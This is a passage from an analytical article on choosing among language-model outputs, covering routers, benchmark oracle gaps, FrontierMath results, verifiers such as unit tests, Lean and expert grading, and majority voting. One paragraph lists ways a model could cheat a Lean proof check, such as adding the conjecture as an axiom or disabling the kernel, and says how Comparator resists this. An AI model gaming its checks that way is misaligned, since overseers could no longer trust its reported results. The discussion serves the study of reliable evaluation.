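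At a threshold of 0.10, the redistribution test detected a gap of 0.054, compared with 0.032 from chance alone (p < 0.001). But a router that sent each problem to the model trained on its subject still did 0.9 points worse than the best single model. The geometry model was better overall and gave at least two correct replies out of 16 on more problems of both kinds. The MathVista model was the better of the two on its own problems only at thresholds of 0.50 and above. At 0.70, the same router gained 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from zero to 4.0. Another router, using four specialised models, gained 3.8 points at that threshold, but this was the only clearly positive result among 36 comparisons.

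Even when models really specialise, routing helps only if the question gives some indication of which model to use and the advantage matters at the level of reliability the user needs. In an artificial test where a visible feature of each problem determined which model was better, a router recovered 0.079 of a gap of 0.146.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found routing similarly difficult with more varied models. He tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks. The best model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. Of four routers, the best captured 9% of that gap, which was indistinguishable from zero, and two did worse than the best single model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, received a short description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same model. Chen concludes that when the leading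 models disagree, a question's text contains little information about which one will be right.

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, also found that all three of their routers almost always made the most common choice. Replacing the question features with random numbers gave the same result. The apparent benefit of routing also depended on the grader. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the benefit was 28.9 points when answers had to match the key exactly and 15.9 when language models judged them.

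### A 27.8-point gap on multiple-choice questions

One of the largest reported gaps between the best model and the oracle comes from Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*). They gave GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions to four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The best model answered 51.0% correctly and the oracle 78.8%, a difference of 27.8 points. Guedes de Souza and Panisson interpret this as a sign that the models solve largely different questions.

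But each question has only four options, so a model can pick the right one by guessing. Suppose all four models can answer the same 34.7% of the questions without guessing, and guess independently on the rest. Each would score about 51%, because a quarter of the guesses are right. At least one of the four would guess correctly on 68.4% of the remaining questions. The oracle would then score 79.3%, 28 points more than any single model, even though all four can answer only the same questions without guessing.

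The real models were not that uniform. Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the questions, which counted as wrong, so it made fewer guesses. With only three guessers, the same calculation gives an oracle score of 72.4% and a gap of 21 points. Different models also tend to make the same guesses, which would lower the oracle score further. The four-option format could therefore account for much of the gap, though the models may also differ in what they know.

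A perfect router would in theory capture all 27.8 points. Each model used greedy decoding, so its answer to each question was fixed and its success rate on that question was either 0 or 1. The ceiling therefore equals the union, and the premium is zero. But when a model picks the right letter by chance, a router has no basis in the question for choosing that model's answer.

More samples may not expose this kind of luck, since a model may prefer the same letter every time. The same concern applies to Fowler and colleagues' result on GPQA-Diamond, where the best model scored 94.0% and the corrected ceiling was 99.0%. Their correction removes luck that varies between replies, but it cannot distinguish a consistent lucky preference from knowledge.

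Guedes de Souza and Panisson also built a router. They trained it on mathematics problems, tested it on GPQA-Diamond, and averaged the results over seven limits on reply length. The router scored 22.9%, compared with 20.3% for their main baseline and 39.2% for the oracle, so it closed 14.1% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. However, always using GPT-OSS 20B scored slightly higher, at 23.4%.

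Removing the answer options is a more direct test. Josef Chen found that for almost every GPQA-Diamond question in multiple-choice form, at least one model in his pool answered correctly. When he asked the same questions without the options, for 12.7% of them no model gave a correct answer.

### FrontierMath, where guessing rarely works

Most FrontierMath answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a correct answer from any model is much better evidence of ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI combined all its runs on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. GPT-5 alone solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once.

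| Source | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems solved by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Other models in Epoch AI's regular tests | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Various experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

The 57% took 127 runs, so no router could have reached that score. The models also overlapped a good deal. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two of the six sources, and only one was solved by GPT-5 alone.

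ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, and it was the only system in the count that could search the web. Some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result, which a search may find. Web access explains the difference more convincingly than a few lucky successes would, though it is a difference in tools as much as in models. The difference also appeared only over repeated runs, since in a single run the agent solved 27% of the problems, slightly fewer than GPT-5.

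Doubling GPT-5's runs added less as the number of runs grew. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it failed every time. Its true success rate on any one of them could still be as high as about 2%. Epoch AI guessed that even with unlimited runs, the models available at the time would together solve less than 70% of the benchmark.

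Epoch AI wanted to see whether later models would improve mainly on the 57% of problems already solved or on the rest. Improvement on the solved problems would mean that models had become more reliable, while improvement on the rest would mean that they had gained new abilities.

On Tier 4, the separate set of research-level problems, much of the improvement has come from problems that no model had solved before. When GPT-5 Pro set a record on Tier 4 in 2025, models had solved only nine of its 48 problems in total, by Epoch AI's count. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Fortune reports that OpenAI changed several other figures in the announcement after publishing it, but not this one.

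The June 2026 revision left 31 of the 43 remaining problems unchanged. Astra scored 97.6%, so it solved about 30 of those 31. Even if those 30 include all nine problems solved earlier, Astra solved about 20 unchanged problems that no model solved in 2025. This count may be off by a few because some problems and scores had already changed before June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

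Some of those 20 may have been solvable in 2025 with more attempts, since GPT-5 Pro had only two at each problem. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. That access cannot explain the whole score, because a model that misses only about one problem must also have solved nearly all the private ones that remain.

For Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI does not appear to have published a comparison of newer models' successes with the 165 problems from 2025. Such a comparison would have to account for the revision, because a newer model's success on a corrected problem might be due to the correction as much as to any new ability. Epoch AI could regrade the 2025 replies to problems where only the answer key changed, but it would have to rerun the old models on problems where the wording changed.

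## Selecting with tests, proofs and experts

Epoch AI can count the FrontierMath problems a model has solved because it holds the answer key. Someone with a new question and ten different replies has no key, so they first need to find out whether anything outside the model can check a reply. Unit tests can check a program, a proof assistant can check a formal proof, and an expert can read an argument. If the check is accurate enough, the user needs only one correct reply in the pool, but when correct replies are rare, the check has to be very accurate.

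### How far to trust an accepted reply

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. A check accepts a correct reply with probability t, its true-positive rate, and a wrong reply with probability f, its false-positive rate. A reply is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted reply is correct is therefore

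pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.05, a thousand replies contain about 50 correct ones and 950 wrong ones. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the check accepts 45 of the correct replies and 95 of the wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted replies are correct. If f is 0.01, only nine or ten wrong replies get through and the figure rises to 83%. The same calculation with t = 0.9 gives these results for other success rates:

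| Success rate | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 4% | 31% | 82% |

If correct replies become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate f has to be about ten times lower for an accepted reply to be as trustworthy as before. Almost all the replies are then wrong, so even a small fraction of the wrong ones can outnumber the correct ones. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an accepted reply is more likely right than wrong only if f is below about 0.0009.

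Rejecting correct replies does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the model can produce more. Suppose 5% of replies are correct (p = 0.05). If a stricter check accepts 45% of correct replies (t = 0.45) and 0.1% of wrong ones (f = 0.001), 96% of the replies it accepts are correct. It needs about 43 samples per accepted reply, compared with 18 for a check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01.

For a given question, the first accepted reply is equally likely to be correct whether it comes on the third draw or the three-hundredth. Suppose 5% of replies are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct replies and 1% of wrong ones. Ten draws then yield a correct first accepted reply 35% of the time, and a hundred draws 82% of the time. More draws cannot raise this above 83%, the share of accepted replies that are correct, although coverage is already above 99% at a hundred draws.

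### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The paper first circulated in 2024 as *Inference Scaling fLaws* and appeared at ICLR in 2026, so its models are old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. The benchmarks were HumanEval (the 164 problems that OpenAI published with Codex) and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks.

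The researchers used each model to generate at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, and kept those that passed each benchmark's original tests. They then ran these programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. A program that passed the original tests but failed the added ones was a false positive. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

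Only the additional tests caught these errors. If the same tests select and grade the programs, every accepted program counts as correct. Brown and colleagues' 56% on SWE-bench Lite has this weakness, since the benchmark's own tests both selected and scored the successful attempts.

The lower a model's single-shot accuracy, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-shot accuracy with any number of samples. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code that happens to pass. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. If two models' wrong programs pass the tests equally often, the model with fewer correct programs will still have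 a larger share of wrong ones among those accepted. The effect also came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the height of the ceiling reflects HumanEval's tests as much as the models.

A second experiment penalized mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a false positive lost between zero and eight, and finding no passing program scored zero. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though generating more samples lost no points. With a penalty of c points, an accepted reply is worth using only if its probability of being correct is above c/(c + 1), which is 80% for a penalty of four. In the example above, replies accepted by the check with f = 0.01 exceed this threshold, but those accepted by the check with f = 0.1 don't.

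Extra attempts can do harm even though the chance that an accepted reply is correct stays constant for any one question, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.5 and half have 0.005, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01. After one draw per question, 97% of the accepted replies are correct, because nearly all of them belong to easy questions. If the model keeps trying until every question has an accepted reply, the figure drops to 65%. The tasks in the experiment were mostly either very easy or very hard. The share of false positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

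*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same ceiling and proves that false positives can lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is averaged over the tasks. With ten samples and f = 0.001, the reduction is at most one percentage point. A user with a strict check can therefore treat it as perfect when drawing a few samples, but not when drawing thousands.

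Repeating the check does not reliably raise the ceiling either. A unit test that misses a bug will usually miss it again, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that even a check with some randomness does not give independent verdicts on the same reply. Repetition raises the ceiling only if it increases t by a larger factor than it increases f.

### Choosing among programs

Programmers often have a few example tests, so they can start by running those on the candidate programs. In Hu's experiment with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, selecting programs with the public tests supplied with each problem closed about 70% of the gap between the first program and the oracle.

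More tests lower the false-positive rate only if they catch different mistakes. Two tests that each let through 10% of wrong programs would together let through 1% if their misses were independent. But a program that fails only on an empty list will pass any number of tests that don't include one. Adding one test with an unusual input can therefore catch more wrong programs than adding twenty that resemble the existing tests.

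When there are too few tests, a model can write more. Each test needs an input and an expected output, and the model may get the output wrong. The test then rejects correct programs and accepts those with the same mistake. This is especially likely if the same model writes both the programs and the tests from one misreading of the task. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and warn that model-written ones could make the problem worse. In Hu's experiment, model-written tests closed only about 23% of the gap, compared with 70% for the public tests.

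Generated tests are safer for ranking programs than for rejecting them. CodeT, a 2022 method, groups programs that pass the same generated tests and ranks a group higher the more programs it contains and the more tests they pass. A single faulty test then has little effect, because few programs will pass it along with the other tests. But if many programs and many tests share a mistake, programs with that mistake can still rank first.

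Another approach needs inputs but no expected outputs. The user runs every program on the same inputs and groups those that return the same results, even if their code differs. Suppose the task is to keep only the positive numbers in a list, and the input is −1, 2 and 5.5. A correct program returns 2 and 5.5, while one that converts decimals to whole numbers returns 2 and 5, so the two go into different groups.

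A selector can then return a program from the largest group, which amounts to a vote on behaviour. If a person is available, showing them an input on which the groups disagree is often better. They can decide in seconds whether 5.5 should stay in the list, and their answer eliminates a whole group of programs. Grouping cannot reveal a bug that every program shares, or one that none of the inputs triggers.

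### What a proof assistant guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in Lean, so the false-positive rate f is close to zero. When f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any success rate above zero, and a single accepted proof is enough even after a thousand failures.

This holds only if the model cannot tamper with the check. A model could declare the conjecture as an axiom, leave a placeholder in place of the proof, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or switch off the kernel. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI runs every submission through Comparator, a proof checker built by the organisation behind Lean to withstand cheating. Comparator checks that the theorem and all the definitions it depends on match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing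 FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Lean itself surely has bugs, but false positives should be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise.

Requiring a Lean proof lowers the true-positive rate, because a correct argument may never be formalised. When an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. A model that has to formalise its own work on a fixed budget may find the right idea but exhaust the budget before completing the Lean proof.

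The larger risk is that the Lean statement differs from the intended one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research conjectures. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not have the intended meaning. Some were mistranslations of a clear source. In other cases the source was wrong or left out conditions that mathematicians take for granted. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. After several attempts to formalise it, the question had extra conditions, including that the polynomial's degree must exceed 3 and must not be a power of two.

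Faulty statements are rare, but they can make up a large share of the successes because they are often easy to prove or disprove. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal conjectures contain a slip that makes them easy, and that a model can settle 1% of the other 980. It will produce about 30 accepted proofs, 20 of them for the wrong statement. The earlier formula applies here, with faulty statements as the false positives. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly use automated provers to help find such errors. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the statements.

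A valid proof can still need much interpretation, as the results of AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-search agent, show. The agent resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. By Epoch AI's count, these nine belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled four of them. For the other three, the proofs covered only some parts of the problem, covered a variant, or depended on the intended definition of "density".

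Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof helps, because the statement can't have been written to fit the proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, the collection already contained a Lean version of the conjecture, so a formal proof could confirm the counterexample against that version.

### Expert grading of 700 attempts

Most mathematics is written only in ordinary prose, where a person has to make the final check. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts found when Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, tried 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. The attempt took one week in December 2025. Aletheia, which runs on Gemini Deep Think, also checks its own proofs, and the researchers sent the experts only those it marked as potentially correct.

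| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Replies that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Replies that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

Of the 200 graded replies, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% answered the question that Erdős meant to ask. The graders found 137 fundamentally flawed. At most 637 of the 700 replies can have been wrong, so Aletheia's false-positive rate in judging its own replies, meaning the share of wrong replies that it accepted, was at least roughly a fifth. Its true-positive rate is unknown because nobody graded the replies that it rejected.

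The 50 replies that were correct but missed the point raise the same problem as a faulty Lean statement. Many arose because technical terms had more than one accepted meaning and the researchers had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site. In one case, Erdős Problem 75, the site had accurately copied the question from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it. Aletheia's solution to the misstated version was not trivial, and the researchers learned of the error only from outside experts.

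The experts took longer to find out whether a result was new than to check whether it was correct. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five after the last round of literature searches and expert consultation. The other eight of the 13 were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues say that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

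Lean could have done part of this work. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a Lean forum thread that Asher (2026) started, Joseph Myers wrote that Lean could help separate the 137 flawed proofs from the 63 valid ones, though not decide whether the valid ones proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, one of the study's mathematicians, had argued for translating the proofs into Lean automatically. He explained in the thread two days after Myers's post that the team decided against it because checking the translated statements would take too much effort.

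Formal proof is more practical for the few results that survive. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven main theorems of two AI-assisted papers. One of those papers builds on Aletheia's solution to Erdős Problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues consider the most interesting of their five.

### Where checking becomes the limit

Checking a Lean proof costs almost nothing compared with finding one, so nearly all the expense of FrontierMath Erdős comes from the attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in its official run of September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

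Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting all attempts, it solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra usually failed on Problems 548 and 571, but both are now settled, and a reliable check meant that no mathematician had to read the failed attempts to find the successful one. The compute for all attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five attempts each. These failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, since even five in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 by 29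 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Written proofs take more effort to check than to generate. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, the organisers ran four systems on ten problems and received 39 submissions. Thirty expert referees graded them, with two or three referees per submission, which required between 78 and 117 reports. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. Epoch AI points out that the organisers would have to repeat this effort for every new system. The systems could also generate 100 attempts each per problem, but that would give the referees 4,000 proofs to read and at least 8,000 reports to write, which no panel could manage.

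Dividing one by the probability from the formula gives the number of replies an expert must read for each correct one. Without a filter, a success rate of 0.05 means the expert must read 20 replies. Aletheia's experts graded about three replies for every technically correct one, 15 for every one that addressed the intended problem and 40 for every new solution.

An automated filter before the expert review can reduce this load, provided it discards few valid proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two such filters on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Both use 16 votes by a language model. In the first, the model votes on whether the whole solution is wrong. In the second, it names specific errors and then votes on whether each is real and serious. The researchers set the thresholds using 100 other solutions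 known to be valid, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions.

At that standard, the vote on whole solutions rejected none of the 58 invalid test solutions. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had received all 16 votes against them, so even a unanimous vote was not enough for a rejection. The vote on specific errors rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and only two of 50 valid ones. If the same rates applied to a pool with a success rate of 0.05, an expert would read between five and six proofs per valid one instead of 20. The saving is likely to be smaller for research proofs, because their errors are probably harder to spot than those in competition solutions.

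## Selecting by agreement among samples

Most questions come with neither tests nor a formal statement, and an expert's time is too expensive for routine replies. The replies themselves still contain some information, because a model that keeps giving the same answer is right more often than one whose answers vary. *Self-consistency* is the standard selector based on this. It takes four steps:

1. Sample several replies to the question, each with its reasoning.
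2. Extract the final answer from each reply.
3. Merge answers that mean the same thing.
4. Return the most common answer.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

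With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

### Deciding which answers are the same

The result of a vote can depend on whether the selector merges equivalent answers before counting. Suppose that of ten replies, two answer 1/2, two answer 0.5, two answer 50%, and four give the wrong answer, 2. If the selector compares the answers as text, the wrong answer wins with four votes to two for each correct form. If it merges the equivalent forms first, one half wins by six votes to four.

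Extracting answers from the replies can also fail. Bay and Yearick could not report a vote for Brown and colleagues' MATH replies because their extractor reads only numbers and many of the answers are expressions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options. After replies that matched none of the options were excluded, four different answers remained.

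Voting is harder to apply to free text, because two summaries of the same document almost never match word for word and every reply would get one vote. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) instead puts all the replies into one prompt and asks the model to pick the one most consistent with the others. If a question asks for a list of names, for example, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others, even if no two lists are identical.

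*Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) objects that picking one whole reply wastes the content of the others, since the quality of a long text depends on all its parts. Its method has the model write a new reply from the content the samples share. Both methods rely on the model itself to judge agreement among the replies, and neither is likely to filter out a mistake that most of them share.

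### Where the vote ends up

If a question has a finite number of possible answers, the modal answer eventually wins the vote as the number of replies grows. Let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer, p₂ the probability of the next most probable answer, and Δ = p₁ − p₂. By the law of large numbers, the share of replies giving each answer approaches that answer's probability, so eventually every share differs from its probability by less than Δ/2. The modal answer then has a share above p₁ − Δ/2, and every other answer has a share below p₂ + Δ/2, which is the same number.

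As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on the question approaches 100% if the modal answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If two answers are exactly tied as the most likely, the vote keeps switching between them. Barring such ties, accuracy over a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, and more samples cannot change that limit.

In the two invented questions from the start, the correct answer to Question 1 has a probability of 0.20 and one wrong answer has 0.35. The correct answer to Question 2 has a probability of 0.30 and no wrong answer has more than 0.10. With ties broken at random, the results are:

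| Replies | Question 1: coverage | Question 1: vote | Question 2: coverage | Question 2: vote | Average for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 22% | 97% | 57% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99% | 2% | over 99% | over 99% | 51% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With more replies, coverage rises on both questions, but the vote becomes more accurate on one and less accurate on the other. On Question 1, the vote is slightly more accurate with ten replies than with one, because the nine rare wrong answers now seldom win and the common wrong answer does not yet reliably beat the correct one. Someone who tested only ten replies might therefore conclude that voting helps a little on Question 1, although with a hundred replies it almost always picks a wrong answer.

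The number of replies a vote needs depends mainly on the gap Δ. After n replies, the modal answer leads the runner-up by nΔ on average, with a standard deviation of √(n(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)). The average lead is two standard deviations when

n = 4(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²) / Δ²

This gives 36 replies for Question 2 and 94 for Question 1. If the top two answers had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, it would give about 5,800. Halving a small gap between the top two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of replies needed, and a question with several close rivals needs somewhat more than the formula gives.

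Bay and Yearick suggest a different guide to how many replies a question needs: the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This is 5.4 for Question 1 and 6.3 for Question 2, which would suggest that Question 2 needs more replies, but Question 1 needs more than twice as many. When the two measures conflict, the gap is the better guide.

### Coverage and voting on stored replies

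In a 2026 preprint, Bay and Yearick measure where the accuracy of voting levels off, using replies that other researchers had collected in 2024. On GSM8K, with 10,000 replies per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a single-shot accuracy of 77% and its coverage reached 100%. Voting accuracy levelled off at 87%, so on about one problem in eight the correct answer was among the replies but did not win the vote. For the 70-billion-parameter version, voting raised accuracy from 93% to 97%.

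The gap was much wider for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, where coverage was 88% and the vote's accuracy was 45%, as mentioned at the start. The vote's accuracy barely changed after about 64 replies. Going from 64 to 256 replies took four times the compute and added more correct answers to the pool, but the vote selected hardly any of them.

As on Question 2, a correct answer doesn't need half the votes if the errors are spread out. If the correct answer has probability p and there are m equally likely wrong answers, each wrong answer has probability (1 − p)/m, so the correct answer is the most common whenever p is above 1/(m + 1). With seven wrong answers, p only has to be above 12.5%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so p has to be above 50%. Voting therefore needs a much higher p when a question has few options or when most of the errors are the same.

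### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Accuracy can peak at a moderate number of votes when a benchmark mixes questions where the model's most common answer is correct with questions where it is wrong. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this with GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks, including AVERITEC, which asks for one of four verdicts on each of 500 factual claims. As the number of calls per claim increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell. More calls helped on a claim where the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. They hurt on another, where it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, because the wrong verdict became more likely to win the vote.

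The arithmetic is simplest with two possible answers. Going from an odd number of votes, K, to K + 2 changes the accuracy on a question with success rate p by a positive factor, which depends only on K, times

(p(1 − p))^((K+1)/2) × (2p − 1)

The last term makes the change positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The power of p(1 − p) shrinks fastest when p is far from one half. Two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier votes were almost tied, which is less likely when p is far from one half.

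Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.85 and half have 0.4. Accuracy on the easy questions gets close to its maximum within the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling for much longer. Average accuracy rises from 62.5% with one vote to 64.6% with three, then falls to about 51% with 101. In Chen, Davis and colleagues' simulations, accuracy on a mixture with success rates of 0.65 and 0.1 fell first and then rose.

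They could predict the number of calls at which accuracy peaks by measuring accuracy at a few settings and fitting a curve. This requires an answer key for a sample of similar questions.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the success rate on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared voting with a single reply on 198 hard science questions. For a small Qwen model, voting lowered the success rate on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For a small Llama model, it lowered the success rate on 65.7% of the questions but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%. The average can rise because the gains can be larger than the losses. On a question with a 30% success rate, voting can gain up to 70 points but lose at most 30.

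### How much voting adds to reasoning models

On MATH-500, reasoning models gain less in absolute terms from voting because they make fewer errors before voting. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models, drawing eight replies per question. Two of the comparisons used the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning switched on and off.

| MATH-500 | Reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|
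| Accuracy with one reply | 94.8–96.4% | 84.4–90.2% |
| Average gain from eight votes | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Share of remaining errors corrected | 25.0% | 24.9% |

Voting corrected the same share of the remaining errors for the reasoning models as for the other models. On the other four benchmarks, which included AIME and GPQA-Diamond, it corrected 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the other models', and the reasoning models also gained more in absolute terms.

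Reasoning also made the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong replies to the same problem give the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, it was 50.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 37.9% without. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning models get different, harder problems wrong, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both versions got wrong at least twice.

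More concentrated errors should make voting worse, since a repeated mistake is harder to outvote. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the replies were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%. These are the questions where the distribution of errors can decide the vote. According to Althoubi, the two effects roughly cancel out.

Harder problems leave more room for selection, but that room is still limited. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 replies was right 78.4% of the time and coverage was 87.7%, a selection gap of 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the pool contained the correct answer only 43% of the time, so no selection method could have corrected the rest of the errors.

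Ma and Zhang also tested whether the same model could correct the vote with further work. They drew eight more replies and overruled the original vote only if enough of the new replies agreed on a different answer. This rarely happened when they required five or six of the eight to agree, and it never happened when they required seven or eight. They then had the model write eight programs to solve each problem and ran them. When they required at least six programs to agree, this method corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones.

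A program that calculates the answer may avoid mistakes that the model repeats in its written reasoning, but Ma and Zhang did not isolate the effect of running the program. None of the models in either study had more than 32 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the strongest current models. When a model's samples almost always agree, as those from Hu's Qwen model did on GPQA-Diamond, voting rarely changes the answer.

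### Weighted votes and early stopping

A plain vote counts every reply equally, whatever its confidence. Confidence-weighted voting instead adds up the confidence of the replies that give each answer. If five replies answer 12 with a confidence of 0.5 each and four answer 15 with 0.7 each, then 12 wins the plain vote but 15 wins the weighted vote by 2.8 to 2.5.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2025) derives the weights from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it reasons. The simplest measure is the average confidence over the whole reply. A high average can hide one shaky step, so the method can also use the least confident stretches of the reasoning or only its final part, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes. A filter can then limit the vote to the most confident replies, such as the top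 10%. A strict filter works best if only a few replies are reliable, but it may discard valid alternatives.

The evidence that weighting improves on a plain vote is weak. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' original experiments with PaLM-540B on GSM8K, weighting replies by their length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, against 74.4% for the plain vote, because the weights were too similar to change much. Without the length adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%.

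Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Five passed the usual significance threshold before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

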